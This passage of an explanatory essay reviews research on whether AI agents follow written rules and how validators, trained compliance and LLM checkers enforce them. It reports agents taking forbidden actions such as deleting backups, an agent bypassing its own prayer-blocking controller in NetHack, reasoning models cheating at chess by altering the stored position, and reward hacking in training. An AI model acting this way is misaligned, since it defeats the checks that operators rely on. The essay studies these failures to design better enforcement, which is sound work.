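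The wording of a rule can also affect whether a model follows it. Programmers often leave rules for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of rules written as direct instructions and 64.2% of those written as conditions. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time however the rules were worded.

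Even an explicit prohibition in the prompt can fail. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents had access to stored instructions that were no longer in force. In 12.9% of trials, they took an action that their prompt forbade. Most of these violations came from a single scenario about deleting backups, and without it the rate was 4.6%. The backup rule was the only one with an exception (written approval from the head of security), and the outdated text in that scenario also included a claim that it took precedence. Either the exception or this claim could have caused the high rate.

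These studies establish the argument's conclusion even without the evidence from chess, because the models were given the rules and still broke some of them.

### Do illegal moves predict broken instructions?

Nobody seems to have measured whether models that make more illegal moves in puzzles also break more written instructions. Kolasani and colleagues compared chess scores with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a moderate positive correlation. That suggests chess draws on some of the same abilities as programming, but programming problems don't test whether a model obeys an operator's rules.

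Combining existing results does not answer the question either. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on most random chess boards with extended thinking off. With thinking on, it came first among the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested on the looser requirements. The thinking setting alone may explain the difference.

A proper study would run a few dozen models on both kinds of test at the same reasoning effort. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the study would need to compare models of similar ability and check whether those that make more illegal moves also break more instructions. Until someone has done this, a company choosing a model should test it on the company's own rules rather than on chess.

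### A forbidden capture

Models can write programs and call software that checks their moves, but this safeguard can go wrong, as Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Plasticity*. They had models play chess against the engine Stockfish over 20 rounds of revision. Between rounds, a model reviewed its training games and revised its own notes and programs, which it could use in later games.

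GPT-5.5 kept losing material early in the game by capturing a pawn on e5 with its knight when the opponent could take the knight. From the fifth round on, its notes included a warning against the capture, and its code contained checks to prevent it. But its program also had an opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, which it consulted before running the checks. In a game after round 20, the program played the forbidden capture from this book on move six. The move worsened GPT-5.5's position by 263 centipawns, and it lost the game.

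The capture was legal in chess, but it broke the agent's own rule about good play. The program played a stored answer from the book without applying the rule to the move, so this was not a failure to reason about the rule. A more capable model running the same program would have made the same capture, while a check just before the program submits a move could have stopped it. GPT-5.5 did fail in another way, by adding more rules against the capture over many rounds without noticing that the book bypassed them.

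A similar rule worked when it was built into the engine. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a game after a poor queen move in the opening, so it added that move, in that position, to a list of moves its engine had to avoid. When the position came up again, the engine played a knight move instead. Singh and colleagues deleted the entry from later versions of the engine, and the queen move came back. Nothing else in the engine had prevented the move, and the entry applied only to that position.

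Claude Opus 5.5 got around a check more directly. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which praying heals a character only under certain conditions, it wrote a controller that blocked risky prayers. It could still send keystrokes directly to the game, and in one early game it prayed that way and died. It then added a rule to pray only through the controller, but later agents with the same files sometimes ignored the rule and died too. A check should therefore cover every way of taking the action, and the agent should not be able to remove it.

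### Unable or unwilling

A model may break a rule because it is unable to follow it or because it is unwilling to. "Unwilling" here means that the model recognises the rule and could comply, but acts against it because something else in the situation has more influence on its choice. The word implies nothing about feelings. GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards look like inability, since nearly all of them came when it was in check and had little to gain by ignoring the check.

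*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied how the prompt phrased a regulation and what it told the agent about enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Some models treated the regulation as fixed. Others complied when the wording was firm and enforcement seemed likely, but less often when the wording was softer or they had a competing goal. Naming a penalty could reduce compliance, apparently because the model then weighed the penalty against the benefits of breaking the rule.

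This suggests a way to distinguish the two causes. Inability can't explain a rise in violations when the penalty falls or a deadline approaches but the task stays equally difficult. It is the better explanation if violations change only with how hard the rule is to apply. The atomic chess games in which models refuted a move and then played it don't fit either pattern neatly.

Some reasoning models have cheated at chess by altering the stored position rather than lose to a strong engine. This behavior is hard to explain as confusion about how the pieces move.

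More reasoning effort or a clearer description of the situation helps a model that breaks a rule because it misreads the facts, but may do nothing for a model that has understood the rule and weighed it against a deadline. A check that blocks the action works in both cases, provided the model can't get around it.

### Stating, training and enforcing

Stating a rule takes almost no effort and often helps a lot. Models played atomic chess far worse when the prompt left out the atomic rule. But in the tests above, models still broke rules they had been given, at rates from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100%.

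Training raises compliance, sometimes by a lot, but it did not come close to guaranteeing compliance in either of two studies. The small Qwen model that Liu and colleagues trained on chess went from rarely giving legal moves to usually giving them. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and the share of its reasoning traces that complied rose from 11% to 27%.

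Training a model only on rules that a program can check, such as word counts, may also produce one that obeys those rules but does its job badly. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and these rules are the easiest to score. Goldstein and colleagues found that a common training set of this kind often led models to satisfy the requirements while neglecting the task, a problem known as reward hacking. Their own training set also rewards the required content, and models trained on it were much less prone to reward hacking.

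An external validator can block a forbidden action before it takes effect. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave models from two providers the same policy for responding to security incidents. The models' proposals broke the policy at different rates, but both rates fell to nearly zero after software checked the proposals. All the violations involved actions that needed approval, a requirement that software can check easily. The experiment never triggered the policy's other kinds of rules, so it didn't test how well the software would enforce them.

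Blocking an action can make an agent less useful, for example when the agent has no other way to finish its task, but it can also help the agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a forbidden action silently corrupts the records and makes success impossible. Blocking that action raised the share of tasks that agents completed.

Checking only the result doesn't show whether an agent followed the rules, because it can break them and still get the right answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between procedural compliance and accuracy for seven models on 12 types of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in particular, sometimes gave correct answers after breaking the required procedure. When the software blocked violations and warned the model, the correlation rose to 0.73, because models that recovered from a warning also tended to finish the task correctly.

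Checking a model's moves against the rules doesn't give it good judgement. Chess models that were given a list of legal moves still chose bad moves from it, and the voting system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi got its method from an outside program.

### Which rules can software check?

A chess program can check whether any move is legal because it has the complete position and an exact rule. Companies rarely have both an exact rule and all the information needed to check whether it was followed. The examples below are ordered from easy to check to nearly impossible to check.

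| Rule | What a checker needs to know | Can ordinary software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the internet | Which connections the agent opens | Yes, by blocking them |
| Do not refund more than $200 without approval | The amount and the approval record | Yes, if the records are right |
| Do not send customer data to outsiders | What the data is and who will receive it | Partly |
| Cancel a booking only after the customer has clearly agreed | What the customer meant | Only in a fixed form, such as a button |
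| Do not mislead | What is true, what the reader will conclude, what the answer leaves out | No, except for narrow cases |

Even an exact rule can fail if the agent lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look harmless because the agent cannot see the fact that makes them violations. For example, an agent might forward a file to a colleague with no way to see that it is confidential. More reasoning cannot recover the missing fact, and a validator that sees only the agent's messages would miss it too. A checking system with access to the relevant facts judged 93.0% of cases correctly, under conditions the researchers call favourable.

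When a rule depends on the meaning of a conversation, a second language model can act as the checker. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built one for an airline's customer service agent. The checker reads the policy and the whole dialogue, and gives the agent instructions as well as blocking its actions. It raised the share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also caught more violations with fewer blocks than software that looked only at the details of each action.

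Such a checker is a language model applying a written rule, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, and any two of them agreed on 94% to 96% of the looser requirements. But each judge passed about 90% of the requirements, so two judges would often agree by chance. After correcting for this, the researchers found only moderate agreement. A company could reasonably use such a judge to compare two versions of a product, but the judge would be a poor last defence against a rare and serious violation.

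The rule "Do not mislead" is hard for both software and model judges to check. Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, and the assistant replies that many customers receive refunds. That may be true, but if the ticket can't be refunded, the reply could still leave the customer believing that it can. A program can compare a quoted price with the price in a database, and it can require every answer about refunds to include the actual terms. These rules are useful, but an assistant could obey both and still mislead the customer by what it emphasises.
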